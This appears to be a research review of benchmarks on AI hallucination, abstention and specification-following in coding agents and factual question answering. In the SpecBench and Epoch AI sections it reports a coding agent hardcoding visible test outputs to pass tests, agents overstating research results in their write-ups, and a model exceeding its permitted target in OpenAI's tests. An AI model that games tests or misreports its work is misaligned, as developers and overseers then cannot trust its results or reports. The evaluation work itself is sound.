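Suppose a question takes two minutes of the developer's time. If the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong error format, and changing it takes five minutes, guessing loses one minute on average, so the agent should choose a format and carry on. If it has a 5% chance of deleting the wrong database, and restoring the data takes 40 hours, guessing loses two hours on average, so it should ask. By this rule, agents should ask more often when a mistake would do more damage, but the agents in Ji and colleagues' study hardly did.

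A wrong default does less harm when it is disclosed, because the developer can correct it before building on it. Wu's software lists its assumptions next to the code. If the developer changes one, such as the use of MD5, the software rewrites only the parts that depend on it. But the best set-up with open models scored only 0.66 out of 1 on a strict measure that combines how many of the known assumptions it found with how many of its entries were right, so a developer who reads only the list could still miss an important choice.

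An agent must notice a gap in a specification before it can ask about it or disclose how it filled it. Noticing gaps appears to be a separate skill from writing code. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best agents solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test whose creators removed tasks with underspecified descriptions. *SLR-Eval* gives agents 58 real design proposals from projects such as Linux and Kubernetes and scores the agents on whether they find and fix the flaws that the projects' experts identified. One proposal, for starting groups of related processes together, did not specify whether one group could run if another group in the same application could not.

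Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 23 agents, at 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the experts' points were missed by every agent. A perfect score would require matching the combined judgement of about 15 reviewers per proposal, so a single human engineer would probably fall well short too.

### Passing the visible tests

Agents can also miss requirements that are in the specification. IFEval and similar benchmarks check short rules in short texts, but a large program can have hundreds of requirements that interact. Developers can't read all the code an agent writes for such a program, so they rely on tests, and the agent works until the tests pass.

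Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much this can hide. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads JSON, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a full specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is:

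gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden results. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

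Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In one case that clearly fits, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software kept the table because its visible score was higher.

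Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and never connected them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. The agent failed to meet a stated requirement, but it didn't cheat.

Even honest work should produce some gap, because the hidden tests are harder. If each feature works 97% of the time, failures are independent, and each hidden test combines three features, the program will pass about 91% of the hidden tests, a gap of six points. Gaps of more than 40 points therefore suggest that most of the faults lie in the connections between features.

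When Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more realistic by adding tests of combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### Tests that enforce invented requirements

Agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code, and a test can contain an invented requirement. If a specification requires only "a minimum password length", a test that checks for a 12-character minimum will fail a correct page whose minimum is ten. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mistake on 291 tasks based on 13 real software projects.

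In each task, the agent receives one requirement and a working implementation, then writes code to check whether any given implementation meets the requirement. The researchers run these checks on the working implementation, on a version that breaks the requirement, and on at least one alternative that differs only in ways the requirement allows. Rejecting an acceptable version is a false alarm. The checks count as faithful only if they judge every version correctly.

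| Agent | Caught the violation | False alarm | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most violations but also raised more false alarms than GLM-5.3, and the two were only three tasks apart on faithfulness. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored clearly better on a benchmark that counted only the bugs found.

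The false alarms probably arise because agents treat details of the implementation they see as requirements. To test this, Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the broken version instead of the working one. They had told the agents to follow the specification and not the code, yet faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 52% to 21%. When its checks conflicted with the code, it often assumed the checks were wrong, and it sometimes ended up with checks that accepted the broken version and rejected the correct one.

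The researchers made the violations hard to catch by keeping only those that the projects' own tests had missed. Agents would presumably catch more ordinary bugs. Claude Opus 5 wrote the broken versions and GPT-5.6 Sol vetted them, which could raise or lower those two agents' scores. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the models' decisions on 98%.

### Ignored rules in complete projects

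Some stated requirements have no effect on whether a program runs, so tests like SpecBench's can't detect when an agent ignores them. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined tests with a code review. It gave six coding agents 20 university programming projects, including a bookstore system and a train ticket system, and allowed between two and 18 submissions per project. Scripts and a judge model then checked the code against each project's rules. The judge model's yes-or-no decisions about rule violations matched those of human reviewers 85% of the time.

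Twenty-seven percent of the submissions passed the tests. An agent could fail several times before it succeeded, so this isn't the share of projects completed. Some submissions failed because large parts were missing. In the train ticket project, every agent built the user accounts and train searches but left out the system for managing seats.

The code review found less obvious violations. Agents used forbidden libraries, gave the finished program the wrong name, left out required files and edited templates despite instructions not to. Lu and colleagues say these violations occurred in a subset of cases but give no rate. Average review scores ranged from 62.5 to 89.3 out of 100, depending on the agent and model.

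How well an agent followed the rules only partly matched how well its program worked. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest review score, 89.3, but scored only 63.8 on the tests. Codex with GPT-5 had the highest test score, 76.7, and a review score of 82.3. Compliance also depended on the agent running the model, since Sonnet 4.5's review score fell to 72.0 when it ran in Codex.

These models date from 2025. Newer ones can handle much longer projects, but they still have trouble following the original instructions throughout. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions and completed all the engineering without help. The paper lists "instruction drift" among five recurring failures, and the researchers behind the original work rejected both of the agents' papers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2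 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, although that standard covers more than following instructions.

### False reports of finished work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did, and that summary can also contain invented content. Suppose the agent that built the sign-up page says that all 14 tests pass, but it never ran them. The developer can catch this by checking the command log.

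A report can also be false without containing invented content. In ProjDevBench, some agents saved their finished code on their own machine but never sent it to the shared repository, even though the instructions required it. If one of these agents then reported the project as submitted, the code it described would exist, but nobody else could see it.

Overstated results are harder to catch, because the work behind them may be real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Although their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

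This test covered one research problem and two models, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate. Epoch AI also already knew how large an improvement was possible, whereas most users who ask an agent to solve a new problem have no such figure to compare with the write-up. They would have to rerun the final experiment or inspect the logs, and a command log can show that an experiment ran without showing whether its result supports the agent's conclusion.

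## Why the ranking of models changes with the task

Every task so far has given the model something to work from, such as an article, a form or a description of the program to write. A *closed-book* test asks factual questions with no source attached, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. The test measures factuality, since there is no source to be faithful to, and whether the model declines questions it can't answer correctly. A model that does well on such a test may still do badly with documents or forms.

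### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a closed-book benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 private questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models get no tools. Its hallucination rate is:

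wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The denominator is every response that wasn't correct, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the original questions. Of the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 86% wrongly, which is about 37% of all questions. It declined or was only partly right on the other 6%. A reader who sees only the 86% could mistake it for the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly.

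The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so a model can make fewer mistakes than another and still have a higher rate. The table shows four models on the current questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rest are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The shares of wrong and declined answers, and the two figures marked "about", are calculated from the published numbers.

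| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus 5.5, yet its hallucination rate is higher. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of the four models and also the lowest net score, because it failed to give a full answer to half the questions.

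A model's hallucination rate can therefore fall whether its accuracy rises or drops. On the older questions, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose by four points. Wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%, a clear improvement. Gemini 4 Argon improved mostly by declining to answer more often. Its rate on the same questions was 15%, but its accuracy was 50%, five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

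### Why two Gemini models are both reported at 4%

Some articles give Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of about 4%, and others give that figure to Gemini 4 Carbon. Both can be right because the rate depends on how much reasoning the user allows. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, both at high effort. The current leaderboard also lists Carbon at medium effort, at 4%.

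LFM3-1.7B ranks third, with a rate of 8%, though its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't store the answers to many specialist questions, so its rate is presumably low because it declines to answer most of them.

The choice of questions also matters. Argon's rate fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Between the two months, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The corrections may explain why Argon's rate fell so much. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong on them, which adds 5 percentage points to its error rate. That matters little for a model that is wrong on 19% of questions, but Argon was wrong on only about 7.5%.

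### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience requires short answers, but a lawyer or a researcher often wants several paragraphs with references. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*, covering legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

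For law, research and medicine, a judge model splits each response into individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a response correctly cites a paper about the SimpleQA benchmark but describes the questions as time-sensitive. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

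Programming responses rarely cite sources, so the judge flags the whole response if it contains a nonexistent package, import or function. The benchmark's average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was real and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. This check covered only about 120 claims, all from the research questions, so there is less evidence that the judge is accurate in law and medicine.

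Without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 53.8%. The other leading models around the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had rates of 60.0% and 61.9%, while several smaller or open models were close to 80%. The rates are high partly because the questions target details that are rare in training data, and partly because a true claim with the wrong source still counts as a hallucination.

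Errors became more common over the three turns in the fields that required citations, but less common in programming. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Programming conversations tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gave models fewer opportunities to invent content. In law or medicine, narrowing could instead increase errors because follow-up questions may require finer details that the model is less likely to know, in which case repeated mistakes would be only part of the explanation.

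In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models declined more often when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right. This explanation fits Eliav's results with the fictional encyclopedia, where the models invented no missing facts, but not the results for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, where most open models accepted the requests.

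### How web search reversed an order

Fan and colleagues also ran two of the models with web search. The table shows their hallucination rates.

| Field | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
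| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, GPT-5.2 had the lower hallucination rate in law, research and medicine, and Opus 4.5 did in programming. With search, the order reversed in all four fields, though the gap in law was small enough to be chance. The other gaps were large. Search also raised two of the eight rates, GPT-5.2's in law and Opus 4.5's in programming.

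On the research questions, search made both models much less likely to cite papers that don't exist. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only to 51.6% for GPT-5.2, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to the kind of source each model chose. Claude cited encyclopedic sources far more often, whereas GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that it could not open. Opus 4.5's lead may therefore reflect its choice of easier sources as much as how carefully it reads. A researcher who needs original papers might still prefer GPT-5.2's references, if someone checks them.

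The amount of reasoning can also change the ranking. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. GPT-5.2 therefore hallucinated about as often as Opus 4.5 with reasoning off, and much less often with reasoning on.

### The same models on different tasks

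Comparing models across tasks requires the same versions in each test, and few versions overlap. The table below includes only exact matches. The figures for answers from memory are AA-Omniscience's rate on its original questions for GPT-5.5 and HalluHard's average without web search for the other models. The figures for summaries come from Vectara's leaderboard, those for social-media posts from Usman's PhantomFill, and those for package names from Churilov's study. Ranges cover results with reasoning on and off.

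| Model | From memory | Summaries | Posts, free text | Posts, required form | Package names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% (AA-Omniscience) | – | 2% | 100% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% (HalluHard) | – | 55% | 0% (refused all) | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 98% | 90% | 4.09% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.8–76.8% (HalluHard) | – | – | – | 4.80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% (HalluHard) | 13.6% | – | – | – |
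| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% (HalluHard) | above 10% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 64.8–71.8% (HalluHard) | above 10% | – | – | – |

The rates in a row aren't comparable because each test counts something different. Two models can be ranked within a column if both figures come from the same test.

The largest reversal is between GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the social-media posts, where GPT-5.5 did far better in free text and far worse with the required form. GPT-5.5's results also show that a model can guess on most of the questions it can't answer from memory and still invent almost nothing about a supplied text, if the format lets it answer that the text doesn't contain the information.

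The order of Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 also changes, with DeepSeek slightly better on HalluHard and Haiku better on package names. This probably reflects the difference between citations and code, because Haiku also had a lower hallucination rate on HalluHard's programming questions, at 62.5% against 67.8% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

Haiku 4.5 has a lower rate than Sonnet 4.6 in all three columns they share, so not every pair reverses. No model appears in every column, and only Haiku 4.5 appears in all three tests of memory, forms and package names. No model has a result for both summaries and forms. The table shows that the order can change with the task, but it has far too few results to show how often this happens.

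Benchmarks that give the same models several tasks provide better-controlled comparisons. Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for long documents, memory and web search. In the results reported by Hacks/Hackers, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same accuracy on documents, at 69.6% and 69.0%. On questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 scored 55.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% on documents, 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with web search.

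Opus 4.5 scored only 30.6% on FACTS, but its average hallucination rate on HalluHard was slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. This is probably because FACTS measures correct answers as a share of all questions, while HalluHard measures unsupported claims as a share of the claims a model makes. A model that often declines to answer will therefore do badly on FACTS but can still do well on HalluHard.

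The ranking can change even between versions of a single task. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' outputs with a fully specified artificial world. On its 12 hardest combinations of task and text format, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning, had average hallucination rates of 17.1% and 17.8%, and each had the lower rate on six. GPT-5.5's rate was 22.9% to Opus 4.6's 7.0% on one combination, but 25.0% to 39.6% on another.

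Fan and colleagues give a reason why models might rank differently when working from a supplied document than when answering from memory. They argue that staying within a document is closely tied to instruction following, because the model has to use only that document when told to. A model that knows a lot has more true background to add, so it may need more restraint to write a faithful summary. This could help explain additions such as "South Korean" in Vectara's tests, but HalluHard doesn't test this explanation.

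### Long briefs and developers' own figures

Most professional work combines a source document with a long list of requirements. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, gives models 100 such tasks, each based on a long PDF, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% at high effort, about level with the best result so far. It passed 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting, but with only 100 tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

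As with long lists of rules, an answer fails if it misses a single criterion, so a pass rate of a third doesn't mean that the answers are mostly wrong. The score also doesn't show whether a failed answer left something out or made something up.

Another benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, addresses the opposite problem, where an answer meets every criterion but contains invented content. It has 120 legal tasks, and its latest version compares each document with the sources. According to Artificial Analysis' site, such an answer gets no credit if the hallucination is material. This rule makes sense for a law firm, but it means a zero can reflect either a missed requirement or an invented case.

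A model can also meet the listed requirements without producing a good document. In September, Gemini 4 Argon met 65% of the criteria on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. Its ratings for analysis and presentation, which come from comparing models' work in pairs, were weaker.

Developers publish their own results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), like Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers hallucinations and obeying restrictions separately. Its hallucination chapter examines performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases are unlikely to be typical conversations, so a hallucination rate based on them is more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often either invents something in ordinary use.

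OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement in staying within a brief. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet when Astra failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, about half the time it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that respects limits on what it may do can evidently still guess at facts.

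OpenAI's launch announcement also gave a hallucination rate for Astra. On the day of release, the page changed this figure from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, according to a *Fortune* investigation summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026). OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test set-up, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. This explanation is reasonable, but a variation of a few points is as large as the rate itself. Artificial Analysis published its 51% rate for the same model on the same day, so its rate and OpenAI's almost certainly measure different things.

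A high score on closed-book questions doesn't guarantee good professional work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and net score, but it was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in the November test of real tasks.

### What a buyer can infer from one score

A single score can help a buyer who knows how it treats wrong answers and refusals. AA-Omniscience's net score assumes that one wrong answer cancels out one right one. If a wrong answer instead costs c times as much as a right answer is worth, and declining costs nothing, the value of 100 questions is:

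number right − c × number wrong

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the net benefit is 79 − 12c for Claude Fable 5.2 and 48 − 2c for Gemini 4 Argon. The two are equal when c is about 3. Suppose a right answer saves an employee five minutes and a wrong one wastes ten. Then c is 2, and Fable is the better choice despite a hallucination rate of more than half. If a wrong answer instead takes an hour to discover and fix, c is 12 and Argon is much better.

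This calculation applies to closed-book questions like the benchmark's. A company that wants a model to fill in forms can't use it, because neither number measures what the model does when a required field has no true value. The company would learn more by running its own form on documents from which it has removed some of the answers, and counting right, wrong and blank entries separately. It should test with the same model version, effort setting and tools it plans to use.

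The trial also has to be fairly large, because it takes about 300 independent cases with no invented content to show that the rate of invention is probably below 1%.

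## Why some models fill a gap and others stop

Running its own forms will show a company how often a model invents entries, but not why one model invents them and another stops. One explanation blames training for compliance:

1. Software can check compliance cheaply, so developers reward it heavily in training.
2. Developers reward abstention weakly or not at all.
3. Some specifications leave no room to abstain.
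4. So when a model lacks a detail that such a specification requires, it invents one.

The last step doesn't follow from the first three alone, because a model can also break the specification openly, as GPT-5.2 did in Niimi's test when it listed conference papers instead of journal articles. The step follows only if training has also made models less likely to break the specification openly than to invent content. That is plausible wherever a program checks the form of an answer and nothing checks the content.

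### What developers reward and what they ask for

There is good evidence that developers can reward compliance directly. Pyatkin and colleagues did so with rule-checking programs, and OpenAI tests its models for the same kind of compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one prompt, a developer limits "HaikuBot" to one haiku per response, a user asks for three, and the model passes only if it writes one. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, although GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses.

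The word "heavily" in the first premise is harder to support, because the Model Spec covers honesty as well as obedience and outsiders don't know how much weight each goal gets in training.

The main evidence for the second premise comes from benchmarks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. They count IFEval among the nine, although its checking program would pass "I don't know" on the ice-rink prompt. Benchmark scores aren't training rewards, but developers use them to choose data and methods, so the scoring can affect the model indirectly.

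Developers' published norms, by contrast, favour admitting a gap over inventing an answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats this as part of honesty and asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant.

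OpenAI's ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0. Penalties of 0.01 points and 100 points for a wrong answer both fit the ranking, but the first makes a guess worthwhile above about 1% confidence and the second only above about 99%.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher. OpenAI evidently produced a more cautious model anyway, which is probably the best objection to the idea that developers must train models to guess because benchmarks reward it.

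### Why rare facts produce errors

Models also start inventing content before they are trained to follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues, who define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, prove that a base model will make factual errors even if every statement in its training data is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Take birthdays. Half the statements in a test are true, and the other half give a random wrong date. A base model can act as a classifier by accepting any statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If it can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, it will also produce wrong dates when it writes:

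error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is small compared with |E| because every person has 364 wrong birthdays. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's text that is above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that is. Pretraining tends to make δ small because its objective is to match the probabilities of real text.

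Models can easily avoid some errors, such as grammatical ones, because the training data contain patterns that recur in every document. But a birthday that appears in a single obituary can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. For facts like this, the base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data, because that share indicates how many facts never appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

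References to books and articles do not fit this account well. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear repeatedly in training data, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The proof applies to base models. Invention isn't inevitable in a finished product, because a developer can train the model to respond "I don't know" except to questions it can answer correctly. But the proof does mean that the tendency to invent facts originates in pretraining, and that compliance training can only preserve or strengthen it.

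### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If an answer is wanted only when the model's confidence is above t, the penalty is:

t / (1 − t)

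For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is zero when p is 75%. At 90% an answer is worth 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it costs 0.6.

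Suppose a test has 60 questions that a model gets right 90% of the time and 40 that it gets right 30% of the time. If correct answers score one point and wrong answers and abstentions score zero, the model scores 66 by answering everything and 54 by abstaining on the 40 hard questions. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, answering everything scores −36 and abstaining on the hard questions scores 36.

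In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
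| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it because it lost seven points.

Stating the penalty also helped by itself. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, telling GPT-5 this raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A model that has been told the penalty can therefore still overestimate its chance of being right.

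Kalai and colleagues also report that the check does better when the stated penalty is zero. That comparison is less informative, because the check then picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

### Training that removes "I don't know"

The scoring rule applies to tests, but researchers have also changed the reward in training and measured the effect on abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

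They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as problems from which they had deleted a necessary fact. In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

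Training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases, after which the models declined between 0% and 16% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions. The improvement carried over from maths to factual questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on maths. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most five percentage points, except on a set of only 40 problems, where it fell by up to ten.

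*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards more directly. The first gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The second gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response is wrong and another abstains, the first reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. The second reinforces the abstention, unless the group contains enough right answers to bring the average to 0 or higher.

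The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B across four sets of factual questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No documents supplied* | | | |
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Neutral score for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| *Retrieved documents supplied* | | | |
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
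| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Neutral score for abstaining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both settings, but it didn't always increase wrong answers. When given documents, Llama learned to find more right answers, and its share of wrong answers fell. A neutral score for abstaining reduced wrong answers far more, but it also eliminated some right ones.

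Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a reward that always scores abstaining above a wrong answer can teach a model to decline everything. All its responses then get the same score, and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) describes this collapse with the reward that Wei and colleagues used, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a similar result as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Wei and colleagues' models kept answering, so the collapse is avoidable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

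These experiments are controlled, so they show that the reward itself can cause or prevent abstention in small models. However, they reward correct answers, not instruction following. Shi and colleagues told their models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, so a model that guessed had failed to use a permitted escape value, and following that instruction more closely would have reduced invention.

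### Instruction tuning and faithfulness

In an older experiment, *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied documents, then trained it on general instructions. Its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness score for summaries and answers in its own words fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell much less for answers copied from the documents.

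Response length can't fully explain why faithfulness fell after instruction tuning. Tuning did make responses longer, which leaves more room for unsupported claims, but faithfulness also fell substantially among responses no longer than the reference answers.

Training in the reverse order weakened instruction following instead. When Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, to use documents, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. The score still fell by 22% in a separate comparison limited to responses of similar length.

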